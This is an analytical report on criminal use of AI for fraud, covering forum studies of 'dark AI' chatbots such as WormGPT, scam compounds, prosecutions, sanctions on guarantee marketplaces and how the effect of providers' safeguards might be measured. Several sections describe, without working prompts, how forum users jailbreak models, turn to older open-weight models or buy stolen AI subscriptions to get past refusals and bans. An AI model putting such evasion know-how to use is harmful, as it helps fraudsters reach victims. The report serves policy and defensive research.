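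The software identified no AI topic that drew more than 100 threads in a month. Those counts are probably too low, since the software failed to sort 44% of the threads in six sections known to be about AI.

### WormGPT and its imitators

Dark AI products are chatbots sold to criminals as unrestricted. WormGPT is the best known. Until late 2024, sellers announced new ones on most of the major forums. Many users asked for free access, but hardly any described using the products successfully. Beginners often couldn't get working code from the products because they didn't know enough to correct its mistakes.

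Discussion of dark AI declined after early 2024. In the second quarter of that year, people who said they had developed one much-publicised product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". They said it actually ran on GPT-J 6B, a small model that anyone could download, and that customers could do as well or better by getting around ChatGPT's refusals.

*What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) found similar doubts among more skilled criminals. The researchers read 163 threads from January to July 2025 on 21 forums, including some that vet their members. Forum users mentioned 27 criminal AI products, 21 of them only once or twice. Experienced users dismissed several as scams or repackaged versions of ChatGPT, and some feared sellers would steal any data they typed in. Paquette works for Flare, the security company that supplied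 the threads, although the paper criticises the security industry's exaggerations.

People still buy these products. CNews' *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО* (2026), a Russian news report from December, describes sellers who pass off ordinary models as hacking software and sell them to beginners, typically for US$20 to 50.

If a dark AI product secretly uses a provider's hosted model, the provider can shut it down by finding the seller's accounts. Customers of a product that uses a downloaded model are paying for something they could have run themselves.

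### Jailbreaks that last a week

A jailbreak is a way of wording requests so that a model does what its developer trained it to refuse. Forum users had early success with jailbreaks, but after late 2024 they found it increasingly hard to get one that worked for more than a week or even a few days. Many thought DeepSeek refused fewer requests than American models did.

Others turned to older open-weight models, where a known jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model. They found that these models were slower and less useful, and that they needed powerful hardware. Dupont and colleagues quote one user who told others that a model on a home computer would never have even 1% of the power of a commercial one.

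Hughes and colleagues call this "compelling evidence" that guardrails (refusals and similar controls) make it harder for novices to use AI for cybercrime at scale. The complaints show that people lose time to refusals, but the paper doesn't count failed jailbreaks or measure how long each one lasted, so how much time they lose is unknown.

Refusals also can't fully explain why novices struggled, because dark AI products without refusals didn't help them much either. The strong models refused their requests and the unrestricted ones were weak, so novices had no good option. That is changing as small downloadable models improve.

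Some users also worried about exposure. Dupont and colleagues found a consensus among them that OpenAI and Anthropic cooperate with the police. One regular advised others to treat every new chat as a visit to an investigator's office and to remove confidential details, even folder names. This concern accounted for only about 3% of the material they coded. It can also work against the providers, since a criminal who follows this advice leaves less evidence.

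### Spam, bots and paid flirtation

Businesses that already relied on volume did adopt AI. Spammers used it to fill websites with articles and collect advertising money, and others ran social media bots or sold e-books for a few hundred dollars a week. Most of this doesn't require a jailbreak, because there is no reason for a model to refuse to write a blog post.

Romance fraudsters used AI to talk to more people at once or to make a few conversations more convincing. One seller of sexual content posed as a woman who didn't exist. The seller answered messages in a cloned voice and, in rare cases, made video calls with a live face swap. In "eWhoring", a related trade, people use someone else's pictures to sell sexual chat. People in both trades still did much of the work by hand. In late 2023, one forum user predicted that 4,995 out of 5,000 members would fail if they tried to copy a successful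 AI-generated influencer.

The users' complaints were often about the market. Customers had grown suspicious of automated chat, and some had left for companion chatbots that don't pretend to be human. One user advised a colleague who worked with a real woman to advertise this and charge more. So the volume of AI content was limiting what these users could earn, regardless of what AI providers did.

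### The first half of 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their collection to 10 July 2026, bringing it to 175,290 threads, and read another 575 of them. Their conclusions barely changed. Claude had become a common programming tool on the forums, but it mainly helped people who could already program. Jailbreaks had become more elaborate, which the researchers took as a sign that the AI companies' countermeasures were fairly successful.

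The trade in accounts had been active for some time, with users looking for cheap premium subscriptions and ways to get round bans. In 2026 the researchers saw notably more scams in this trade, generally by people who took money for access to Claude that they didn't have. They also saw more talk of phone farms, which are racks of real phones that make one operator look like many customers and help bot operators get past technology companies' device checks. A group that needs a phone farm has to pay for the hardware, but the paper doesn't say how many of these checks belonged to AI providers.

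This update is weaker evidence about fraud than the original study. An AI model picked 548 of the 575 threads, and the researchers had already found that its choices leaned heavily towards programming.

They advise governments and companies "don't panic". They want AI companies to keep strengthening refusals, because even controls that people can defeat make it harder to build a large operation. They also say such controls can't deter motivated attackers.

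### Why security companies report a boom

Companies that sell protection against cybercrime describe a much more active market. Halcyon, which sells anti-ransomware software, counted 38 posts about AI tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026, according to CSO Online's *AI tools becoming hot commodities on ransomware marketplaces* (2026). Halcyon named WormGPT as the leading unrestricted model. In the forum study, WormGPT never appeared in 25 or more threads in a month.

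Both counts could be right. Halcyon included Telegram channels and criminal marketplaces, where a seller can post one advertisement hundreds of times, whereas a single forum thread may contain a whole debate. A few very active sellers could also account for a 39-fold rise in two months. Третьяк (2026) reports in *Дипфейки и джейлбрейк* that the Russian company RED Security examined more than 700,000 advertisements and found that demand for AI crime tools had risen about fivefold in a year. None of these figures shows how many buyers got a product that worked.

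Sophos, another security company, has described similar evidence in two ways. In June 2026, Sophos' *AI in the underground* said that only a limited number of criminals had added generative AI to their tools for deceiving people, and that many sellers' claims were unverified. A month later, Sophos (2026) said that AI-assisted deception had moved "from experimental to operational". Its examples were underground advertisements for voice bots, romance-fraud personas and fake profile pictures, all of which had appeared in the June post. An advertisement shows that somebody hopes to sell a tool, but it doesn't show that the tool is part of a working operation.

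Academics without a product to sell found much less discussion of AI. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched about 373,000 posts and comments in nine fraud and hacking communities on Dread, a dark-web forum. Only 0.3% contained any of the AI terms they searched for. General models such as ChatGPT accounted for 968 matches and dark AI products for 109. The communities devoted to exploiting banks and laundering money produced eight AI-related posts and comments in total.

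That search probably missed some discussion because its terms didn't include "AI" on its own. Dread's fraudsters also deal largely in stolen cards and bank accounts, where a charming chatbot is less useful than in romance baiting. Sundriyal and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the use of AI in fraud had reached its limit, was still spreading, or just wasn't discussed in semi-public forums.

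### Prices as a measure

Hughes and colleagues suggest that the prices of illicit services could show how well refusals work. Their example is a seller who in 2023 charged US$1 for an AI-generated nude image of any woman the customer chose. Customers had a reason to pay if the mainstream image models refused to make such images. The price should fall if a popular model stopped refusing, because people could make the images themselves, and rise if refusals became harder to defeat. They don't track any price over time, so this is only a proposal.

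For text models, the most informative figure would be how much more criminals pay for a model that doesn't refuse. Suppose an ordinary subscription costs US$20 and an equally good model without refusals costs US$60 (invented prices). The buyer then pays US$40 to avoid refusals. The comparison fails if the unrestricted model is worse, as dark AI products usually have been. Antipov (2026), in *Подписка 8 долларов. Модель без цензуры. В Даркнете открылся супермаркет кибероружия*, reports an "uncensored" model for US$8. A price that low might mean that refusals are easy to avoid, or that buyers don't expect much.

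Researchers would also need to know how much people buy, because tighter safeguards should raise prices and reduce sales, while growing demand should raise both. Dupont has proposed tracking how often sellers mention AI in their listings, according to Help Net Security's *AI is becoming part of everyday criminal workflows*. That would help measure supply, but not sales.

Different prices also reflect different controls. In June 2025, a seller on the forum Exploit offered Google accounts with a US$250-a-month AI subscription for US$80 each. That price reflects how easily people can steal or fake subscriptions, not how well Google's refusals work. A fraudster who only needs affectionate messages translated would probably pay almost nothing extra for a model without refusals, because ordinary ChatGPT will translate them.

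### From novices to organised groups

That near-zero premium is the main reason not to apply the forum findings directly to scam compounds. Novices often want a model to teach them a crime or write malware, which it may refuse to do, whereas the compound workers' requests to ChatGPT are routine and give it no clear reason to refuse.

Organised groups can also pay to get past an obstacle that stops a beginner. In May 2025 a Dread user offered US$120 an hour for help finding and setting up AI that would answer illegal questions. A few hours at that rate might be too much for a teenager, but a group that takes thousands of dollars from a single victim can easily afford it. Skilled programmers on the forums offered to host models for customers or build automated calling systems, including one for bank and cryptocurrency fraud. Sophos has seen more offers to hire or work with AI specialists since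 January 2026.

Size can be a disadvantage, though, because a large group needs many accounts, and investigators can link them to each other. Account controls may therefore hinder organised groups more than refusals do. The forum study is of little use for testing this because its strongest evidence is about jailbreaks.

The forum evidence also can't show what professional groups do in private. Hughes and colleagues set out to study the ordinary cybercrime underground, not serious organised crime, and they suspect that only more professional operations use deepfakes in commercial fraud. They argue that if AI had transformed cybercrime, somebody would have started selling tools or guides on the forums. But Haotian AI and the romance-scam bot served their customers on Telegram, and the dating-app studio, which was operating during the period of the second forum sample, had no need to advertise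 its methods anywhere.

A decline in discussion is just as hard to interpret. The researchers took the decline in dark AI threads as a sign of disappointment, but they think threads about automated article-writing declined because the methods had started to work and people no longer needed advice. They based both interpretations on what the posts said, since the counts alone would fit either explanation. Successful criminals also have a reason to keep quiet, so complaints probably make AI look less useful than it is.

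Silence on the forums is weaker evidence about organised groups than about beginners, as a rough calculation with invented figures illustrates. Suppose that a new AI technique has a 50% chance of being widespread in each group. If it were widespread among beginners, there would be a 90% chance of seeing it mentioned on the forums, but if it were widespread among organised groups, the chance would be only 20%. When nobody mentions the technique, the probability that it is widespread falls to 9% for beginners but only to 44% for organised groups.

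## What have police, courts and sanctions added?

Police and courts can jail fraudsters and confiscate their money, and sanctions can help close the marketplaces where they buy tools. These measures work whichever AI model a group uses. But they are slow, and the trade often moves elsewhere. After Telegram shut down Huione Guarantee in May 2025, a rival marketplace matched its former volume within six weeks. There is little sign in public cases that AI providers' records led police to a suspect, and no court is known to have held a provider liable for a fraud group's use of its model.

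### Stolen access and forged passports

Microsoft brought the best-known case over stolen access to a hosted model. It sued a network it calls Storm-2139 in a Virginia federal court in December 2024, and the court unsealed the case in mid-January, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) alleges that members collected customers' credentials from public sources and used them to access accounts with AI services, including Azure OpenAI, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models to businesses. Microsoft named four developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It also traced two people to Illinois and Florida but withheld their names, The Record reported.

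The network's customers made sexual images of celebrities without consent rather than running scams, but the case matters for fraud because a scam group could buy the same kind of access. Microsoft got a court order to seize a website central to the operation. Banning the stolen accounts would have left that site running. But a civil suit can't imprison anyone, and an American judgment is hard to enforce against a developer in Iran.

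American prosecutors went further against OnlyFake, the forged-document website. Its creator, Yuriy Nazarenko, told his story in *The Confessions of an AI Fraud Kingpin* (Cox, 2026). He began by editing passports by hand in Photoshop, and a good one could take him a week. He then made templates and built a website that filled them in automatically. He added generative AI only later, when it became widely available, so stricter image models wouldn't have prevented the business from starting.

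Nazarenko pleaded guilty in February 2026 to conspiring to commit fraud with identity documents. According to the Justice Department's *Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*, the site offered driving licences for all 50 American states and passports for about 56 other countries, in packages of up to 1,000. The department doesn't mention AI in the announcement. Prosecutors didn't need to, since selling a forged passport is a crime whether it was made with a model or by a person using Photoshop.

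OnlyFake's creator agreed to forfeit US$1.2 million, which equals the sales of 80,000 documents at the site's price of US$15 each. Prosecutors counted at least 10,000. Their count may be far too low, or his cryptocurrency may have risen in value. He faced up to 15 years in prison, but the judge decided that the year he had already served was enough, according to Law360's *'OnlyFake' Website Creator Headed Home After Year In Jail*.

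The forgery trade continued after Nazarenko's arrest. Frank on Fraud's *OnlyFake Boss Arrested For Creating 10,000 Fake Digital IDs* found the OnlyFake website still online, though probably with nobody to fill the orders. Cox reports that OnlyFake inspired copycats and that the FBI shut down some of its competitors. Buyers could also use ProKYC, which was on sale almost a year before Romania extradited Nazarenko in September 2025. No charges are publicly known against Haotian AI, the best-known face-swap vendor.

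### A cloned boss and a handwritten script

The largest recent prosecution of people accused of using AI for fraud concerns alleged thefts from companies, not from lonely individuals. In November 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people over the theft of more than US$129 million between July 2024 and February 2026. ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026) describes the alleged method. A caller used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice or image and asked an employee for help with a confidential deal. The caller then referred the employee to a "lawyer" at a large international firm, and the employee wired money to an account the group controlled.

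People did much of this work. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys* that one defendant usually played the lawyers and kept a handwritten script, titled "Lawyer Call", for persuading victims not to talk to their colleagues. Another was convicted in 2008 of conspiracy to commit bank fraud, long before anyone could clone a voice from a short recording.

ABC News lists the losses of six victims, which total about US$32 million, an average of US$5.3 million each. A group taking that much could easily afford a hundred times the usual price for a cloned voice. The news accounts don't identify the software, so we can't tell whether a commercial provider could have refused the work. Police in Spain and Britain arrested the three suspects between June and September 2026. They are awaiting extradition, and no court has tested the allegations.

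A Hong Kong case is a closer match for romance baiting. In October 2024, police there arrested 27 people over a scam that had allegedly taken about US$46 million from victims across Asia. The police said the group used deepfakes to pose as attractive women on video calls and steered victims to a fake cryptocurrency platform. It had recruited digital media graduates and worked with technicians abroad, so it would be better placed than most groups to replace a tool it lost. The police announced arrests in another deepfake romance case in January 2025.

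Police in Spain arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people and obtain digital certificates, which carry legal weight as signatures. He used face-swapping software, forged documents and a lighting rig that imitated the documents' security features. According to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026), the software failed for a moment during a live check and showed his real face to the camera. He appears to have worked alone, so the case shows little about organised groups. But the company he was trying to deceive provided the evidence, rather than the software's supplier.

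### Six weeks from Huione to Tudou

Many sellers who supply scam compounds depend on "guarantee" marketplaces such as Huione. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* explains that a new vendor first pays a security deposit, often several thousand dollars for cybercrime services. The marketplace can use this deposit to compensate cheated customers. If the marketplace closes, a vendor may lose both its deposit and its customers. Losing the deposit is bearable, though, because three annual licences for Haotian AI's software, at US$1,998 each, would cover a US$5,000 deposit.

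In May 2025 the US Treasury proposed cutting Huione off from the American financial system, and Telegram banned Huione Guarantee. Payments into the marketplace fell almost to zero, but its merchants moved at once to Tudou Guarantee, in which Huione owned a 30% stake. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* cites research by the tracing company Elliptic, which found that by 23 June Tudou had more than doubled its users and was taking in as much as Huione had before the ban.

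Telegram banned a third marketplace, Xinbi Guarantee, in the same month. Xinbi rebuilt on Telegram under its own name, and its daily takings nearly doubled by late December. Tudou's trade, by contrast, eventually fell by about 74%, and it announced its closure in January 2026. Xinbi and a growing number of smaller markets took over much of the business.

The closures still caused trouble. TRM Labs found administrators on other messaging platforms complaining of overwhelming workloads and warning customers of slower, poorer service. It also argues that investigators can follow stolen money more easily when launderers don't have a marketplace's shared wallets to hide it in. TRM Labs sells tracing software, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the reasoning is sound. Even a group that finds a new marketplace in a week may have exposed itself during the move.

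On 9 September 2026 the United States then imposed sanctions on Xinbi itself, seized the marketplace's Telegram channels and took US$52.8 million from 52 cryptocurrency wallets. Britain had sanctioned Xinbi in March. *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* (Reddick, 2026) reports that more than 4,600 vendors had been using Xinbi the week before the US action, selling stolen data, money-laundering services and deepfake tools, among other things.

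The government seized about 0.3% of Xinbi's takings since 2022, which TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026) estimates at US$17 billion. Early in the year, TRM Labs had put the figure at US$8.9 billion. If the two estimates are comparable, Xinbi took in about US$35 million a day between them, and the seizure equalled a day and a half of takings. However, part of the increase may come from wallets that TRM Labs identified later.

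The sanctions may do more damage than the seizure. Xinbi had spent over a year moving its users to a separate messaging app, SafeW, and a payment service, XinbiPay, to survive another Telegram ban. The Treasury sanctioned the developers of both, so this time it hit the replacement as well as the original. Xinbi told users it would switch to a cryptocurrency that is harder to freeze. Elliptic's cofounder, Tom Robinson, expects it to try to relaunch but thinks the sanctions will make that very difficult. It isn't yet clear where the 4,600 vendors have gone.

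Companies can also use the courts against this infrastructure. In November 2025 Google sued the unnamed operators of Lighthouse, a kit for sending fake delivery and road-toll messages and copying trusted websites. Google reported within days that the service had shut down. The suit concerned phishing, not misuse of an AI model. A month later Google sued the people behind Darcula, a similar kit.

### Compounds and a US$15 billion claim

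The largest financial action against a compound operator came in October 2025, when prosecutors in New York charged Chen Zhi, chairman of Cambodia's Prince Group, with conspiring to commit wire fraud and launder money through forced-labour compounds. They also asked a court to confiscate about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth some US$15 billion, and the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Chen and his company, as Gibson Dunn's *Digital Assets Recent Updates* (2025) summarises. The charges were not based on the use of AI. Cambodia later sent Chen to China, which makes an American trial unlikely, but prosecutors can still pursue the bitcoin without him.

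Raids on individual compounds have had mixed results. After the authorities seized the Shunda compound in Myanmar, two of its alleged managers tried to set up the same business in Cambodia. They tried to return to Myanmar in 2026, and Thai police arrested them for immigration offences, according to Money Laundering News (2026). The Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force Takes Major Actions Against Southeast Asian Scam Centers* describes a wider operation in which American authorities charged two Chinese nationals and seized 503 scam websites.

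Enforcement has followed the scam industry beyond Asia. Reddick reports that an American team helped police in Madagascar close 13 scam centres run by Chinese syndicates. They arrested dozens of alleged leaders, who were soon on their way back to China.

In November 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had acted in more than 400 cases, involving over 800 defendants, since a presidential order in March. Seizures totalled nearly US$17 billion, according to *US seizes nearly $17 billion in global war on scam rings* (Markovic, 2026). The campaign also dismantled 29 compounds and freed more than 2,200 trafficked workers, according to *DOJ Charges More Than 800 in Massive Scam Crackdown, Recovers Billions* (Chastain, 2026).

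The cases behind these totals range from fake jury-duty calls linked to a Georgia prison to compounds abroad, and many may have had nothing to do with AI. If the US$17 billion includes the bitcoin claimed from Chen, that one case accounts for most of it. The government's Scam Center Strike Force, which focuses on Southeast Asia, had restrained about US$1.08 billion by late November, according to the Justice Department's *Scam Center Strike Force* page. The 2,200 freed workers equal less than 1% of the estimated 300,000 people whom traffickers have forced into the region's compounds.

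### Did AI companies help police find anyone?

The best-documented cooperation between technology companies and police is "Disruption Week", which the strike force held in Washington in May 2026. Federal investigators gave companies information about specific targets in Southeast Asia. The companies combined it with their own data, then shut down accounts, servers and internet connections. The IRS's *Scam Center Strike Force announces results* (2026) lists Apple, Coinbase, Google, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX among the participants, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

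The companies disrupted criminal activity on more than 1.4 million social media and email accounts, and Thai police arrested seven people. Google and Microsoft both provide AI models, but nothing in the announcement suggests that records from those models played a part. A scammer's phone number, email address and internet connection are probably better leads than a request to translate a love letter, which usually doesn't point to a person or a building.

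The companies also passed on names of suspects and scam platforms for possible prosecution, so more arrests may follow. OpenAI told the authorities what it knew about the Poipet group, but nobody has publicly linked an arrest to that information. Police have good reasons not to reveal how they found someone, and a case can take years to reach court, so the lack of a public example is only weak evidence that the tips are useless.

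AI providers' records could be more valuable once police have a suspect. Prosecutors in a scam compound case have to separate the managers from the captives, who may have typed most of the messages. A recorded request to calculate salary deductions or translate an order to staff could help identify a manager. None of the cases above is known to have used such records.

### Who pays when a model helps a scammer?

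Victims who want compensation from an AI provider would face a difficult case in the United States. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that Twitter, Google and Facebook had helped the group by letting it use their services. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled that liability for aiding a wrong requires conscious and culpable participation, and that offering a service to everyone and failing to remove the terrorists didn't meet that standard.

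That case concerned an anti-terrorism law, but the court relied on general principles that a judge could also apply to fraud. A provider whose model translated a scammer's messages along with everyone else's would have a strong defence. The defence would be weaker if WhatsApp had warned the provider about a particular account and the provider had kept taking that customer's money. This gives providers a reason not to investigate fraud, since one that investigates and acts too slowly could be easier to sue than one that never looked.

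Regulators have also argued that a company breaks the law by supplying the means of deception. In 2024 the FTC made this argument against Rytr, an AI writing service that could produce detailed fake customer reviews. Rytr settled and agreed to stop offering the feature. The FTC cancelled the resulting order in December 2025, saying it unduly burdened AI innovation. The case did not involve an organised fraud group, but it came closer than most to holding a provider responsible for what customers did with its text.

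Sanctions could create a more immediate risk for AI providers. TRM Labs explains that American companies generally may not deal with anyone on the Treasury's sanctions list, and that the Treasury can fine them even if they didn't know whom they were dealing with. In principle, this would apply to an American AI provider that sold a subscription to Xinbi or a Prince Group company. Sanctions give providers a stronger legal reason to check their paying customers than fraud law does. But a sanctioned group would be very hard to spot if it used a reseller or a worker's personal account.

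### The price of a ban and the price of an arrest

One successful prosecution penalises an offender far more than one ban. If a replacement account cost US$40, an invented price, Nazarenko's US$1.2 million would have bought 30,000 replacements. His prosecution also put him in prison for a year, which a ban cannot do. For a whole fraud group, the comparison also depends on how likely each penalty is.

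Suppose that a compound has 100 workers using AI and a 1% chance each year of police seizing US$10 million from it. Its expected loss from seizures is US$100,000 a year. If a provider closed each worker's account once a month, replacing the accounts at US$40 each would cost US$48,000 a year. Weekly closures would cost about US$208,000, more than the expected loss from seizures. If the chance of a seizure rose to 5%, that expected loss would be US$500,000 a year, more than the cost of weekly closures. These sums leave out the work lost while staff switch accounts and the managers' fear of prison, which could matter more to them than the money.

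Providers can act faster than police and courts, because they can close an account on the day they find the fraud, before a victim has made the last payment. OnlyFake became widely known in early 2024, but the court didn't sentence its creator until June 2026. The three people accused of imitating chief executives had allegedly been doing so for almost two years before the first arrest.

A group can avoid those closures by running an open-weight model on its own machines. But it still has to receive victims' money, pay its launderers and house its workers, and police can intervene at each of those points.

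## Can the effect on fraud be measured?

Researchers could measure how much fraud providers' safeguards prevent, but nobody has published such a study. The loss figures people usually cite measure stolen money, not the thefts that a safeguard stopped. Research on takedowns of other criminal services offers better methods. In the best-documented case, many of the closed services were back within a day or two but had lost most of their visitors.

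### What the FBI counts as AI-related

Americans reported losing US$20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The bureau counted AI-related complaints for the first time and recorded 22,364, with losses of US$893 million, or about 2% of all complaints and 4% of all losses.

The label means only that the complaint mentions AI. It misses every victim who didn't know that a model had written the messages. It could also include somebody who lost money to a fictitious AI trading robot, even if the scammers never used a model. Investment complaints that mentioned AI accounted for US$632 million, against more than US$8.6 billion for all investment complaints. The FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims don't realise how far AI was involved. That may be right, but the gap would look the same if most of those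 scams had used no AI.

The AI-related complaints also have a higher average loss, at US$39,900 against US$20,700 for all complaints. Much of the difference comes from the mix of crimes, since investment fraud makes up about 19% of the AI-related complaints and only 7% of the total. Among investment complaints alone, the averages are proportionally much closer, at about US$145,000 and US$118,500.

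The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) estimates AI-enabled fraud at US$6.3 billion. This figure and the federation's estimate for all online crime are each about seven times the FBI's equivalent, so the federation seems to have scaled up the FBI's numbers to allow for unreported crime. Scaling them up adds no evidence about who used AI.

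The FTC recorded about US$16 billion in reported fraud losses in 2025, up about 25%. This total doesn't separate out fraud that used AI. It also can't be added to the FBI's total, because the FTC's database includes reports from other government agencies. The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* quotes an FTC official who attributes part of the rise to a sharp increase in reports of losses above US$100,000. A few thousand very large thefts can therefore change the national total, regardless of how many scam messages are sent.

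### Britain up, Singapore down

Criminals stole £1.28 billion from British bank customers in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026). Tennant, in *UK fraud losses close to £1.3bn, reveals new report*, attributes the growth largely to AI. But losses to chief-executive fraud and impersonation scams, where a cloned voice should help most, fell to record lows, while investment, romance and purchase scams reached record highs. AI may have contributed to those increases, but it can't fully explain why some types of fraud rose and others fell.

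Losses also depend on what banks do to stop fraud. BioCatch, a fraud-detection company that partnered on the report, recorded a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British financial institutions, while confirmed fraud cases across the industry rose by 11%. The two figures don't cover the same crimes, but they suggest that a large change in scammers' activity can produce a much smaller change in successful thefts.

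The rules that make British banks reimburse victims may also have changed which types of payment fraudsters use. Which?, a consumer organisation, points to sharp growth in fraudulent transfers between accounts at the same bank and in those sent abroad, neither of which the rules cover. It treats the growth as a sign of more sophisticated AI scams. Fraudsters may equally have moved to these payments because banks had less reason to stop them.

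In Singapore, scam losses fell by 17.9% in the first half of 2026, to S$410.6 million, although scammers could use better models than a year earlier. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* (2026) lists many possible reasons, including orders to Apple, Google and Meta to combat impersonation, a limit of ten postpaid SIM cards per person, and the blocking of 52,200 malicious websites. The police say several factors contributed but don't estimate the share of each.

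Even the size of the fall is uncertain because the police revise their figures as they reclassify cases. They first put losses for the first half of 2025 at S$456.4 million and later raised this to S$500.2 million, an increase of almost 10%. The revision for the first half of 2024 was much larger, from S$385.6 million to S$522.4 million, as The Star's *Scam victims in Singapore lost S$456mil in first half of 2025* (2025) reported. If the 2026 figure rose by as much as the 2024 one did, it would reach S$556 million, which is 11% above the revised 2025 figure.

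### Scams that pay AI vendors

Chainalysis has compared scams with and without links to AI vendors. Burns Koven told the Senate that those with links took an average of US$3.2 million each, 4.5 times the US$719,000 taken by the others. Chainalysis counted a scam as linked if it had visibly sent cryptocurrency to Chinese vendors of face-swapping software, deepfakes or language models, many of them on Telegram. A compound would therefore count as unlinked if its workers used free ChatGPT accounts or if it paid for AI by card.

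Successful scams can also afford more tools. Burns Koven reports that scams using bought phishing kits took 688 times as much money as regular scams, and those buying social media accounts in bulk took 238 times as much. A kit is very unlikely to multiply a scammer's income by 688. More likely, large professional operations buy kits and small ones don't, and the same pattern could explain some or all of the AI gap.

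The testimony presents the gap as evidence that AI helps scammers reach more people and makes the larger scams more persuasive. The figures support the first claim better than the second. Scams with AI links had about nine times the median daily revenue (US$4,838 against US$518) and about nine times as many transfers a day (35.1 against 3.9), so the typical payment was probably about the same size. This is a rough check because it combines medians with averages.

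A fairer test would follow the same scams from before their first payment to an AI vendor until some months after it, and compare them with similar scams that bought nothing. It would measure how much the vendors' tools help scams, but not how much fraud a big provider's refusal or ban prevents, because Haotian AI and its competitors mostly operate outside the big providers' controls.

### Three scam checks for every scam

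OpenAI estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams "up to three times more often" than scammers use it for scams. It hasn't published its method. At an OpenAI event, one of its investigators described the estimate as a ratio of interactions, not of people or money.

OpenAI can count only the scam use it recognises. Suppose that people check suspected scams three million times a month and that OpenAI knows of one million interactions by scammers (invented figures), a ratio of three to one. If OpenAI had recognised only a fifth of the scammers' interactions, the true number would be five million, more than the number of checks. The published ratio would also fall if OpenAI became better at finding scammers.

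Counting interactions is also a poor way to measure harm, because one warning might save a pension while another might go to someone who had already decided not to pay. OpenAI says that for every scam operation in its October 2025 report, it also saw ChatGPT correctly identify the scam for someone. This is good evidence that the model can help potential victims, but even an exact ratio of protective to fraudulent uses would not measure the effect of the bans.

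### The missing comparison

The effect of a safeguard on a fraud group is the difference between how much fraud the group commits with the safeguard in place and how much it would have committed over the same period without it. Nobody can observe both, so researchers usually compare the group with a similar one that the safeguard didn't affect. But the groups that providers ban are probably larger or more careless than those they miss.

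Victims' complaints can't show which safeguard failed, because someone who receives an affectionate message can't tell whether it came from ChatGPT, a downloaded model or a worker following a script.

Comparing fraud before and after a new control is no easier, because so much else changes at the same time. In April 2026, the month Anthropic's identity checks began, Singapore restricted new cryptocurrency accounts for certain people and Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K2.6. Cambodia was still cracking down on compounds. A fall in romance baiting that summer could have come from any of these, and a rise wouldn't prove that the identity checks had failed.

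The effect may also be too small for national statistics to detect. In the invented example earlier, a worker who loses a hosted model and switches to the best replacement keeps up 27 conversations instead of 30. If bans kept a third of all workers on the replacement at any one time, total conversations would fall by about 3%. That would matter to thousands of people, but a 10% revision to the loss figures would hide it.

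### Closing the websites that sell attacks

Police have repeatedly acted against "booters", websites that flood a target with internet traffic to knock it offline. A typical booter charges about US$20 a month (Clayton and Kristoff, *Assessing the Aftermath*, 2023). Outsiders can count these attacks, unlike the messages romance fraudsters send, because researchers run decoy machines that look like the ones booters exploit and record each attempt to use them.

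*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) analysed five years of such data, using a statistical model to estimate how far attacks fell below their expected level after each intervention. Publicity about court cases had no consistent effect, and closing a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. The effects of wider interventions lasted longer. *Assessing the aftermath* (Vu, Collier and colleagues, 2025) studied two waves of website seizures that began in December 2022.

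| Intervention | Change in attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|
| A hacking forum closes its booter section, 2016 | Significant fall | 13 weeks |
| FBI-led seizures and arrests, December 2018 | Fall of about a third | At least 10 weeks |
| First wave of international seizures, December 2022 | Fall of 20–40% | About six weeks at most |
| Second wave, 2023 | Little change | – |

Over half of the sites seized in the first wave returned, typically within a day, and all those seized in the second wave returned, typically within two days. But the returning sites had 80–90% less traffic than before, because customers didn't find or trust the new addresses. Anyone who measured only how quickly the sites returned would have concluded that the first wave achieved almost nothing.

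The choice of data also matters. APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020) describes a separate study of the 15 domains seized in 2018. Within three days, one booter's replacement address was among the world's million most popular websites, and the researchers found no relief for victims. They measured traffic passing through large networks. Collier and colleagues, who used decoys and the booters' own counts, reached a different conclusion about the same operation.

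The UK's National Crime Agency tried a cheaper approach from late 2017, buying search advertisements that told young people looking for booters that using them was illegal. Over the next six months, attacks on British targets stopped growing while those on American targets continued to rise. The comparison with the United States makes this better evidence than a before-and-after count, though something else could have changed in Britain at the same time.

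### Where the dealers went

Closing a dark-web market mostly moves its trade to other markets. In *Collective Dynamics of Dark Web Marketplaces* (2020), ElBahrawy and colleagues traced 133 million Bitcoin transactions around 24 unexpected closures. Most of the users who moved went to a single surviving market, usually the largest, and their trading soon recovered. Tudou's rapid growth after Huione closed fits this pattern.

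In *Do Police Crackdowns Disrupt Drug Cryptomarkets?* (2017), Décary-Hétu and Giommoni found that Operation Onymous, a police action against many drug markets in November 2014, had an effect limited in time and scope. Many dealers retired, but prices didn't rise, probably because enough other dealers remained. So a stable price doesn't prove that nobody left the market.

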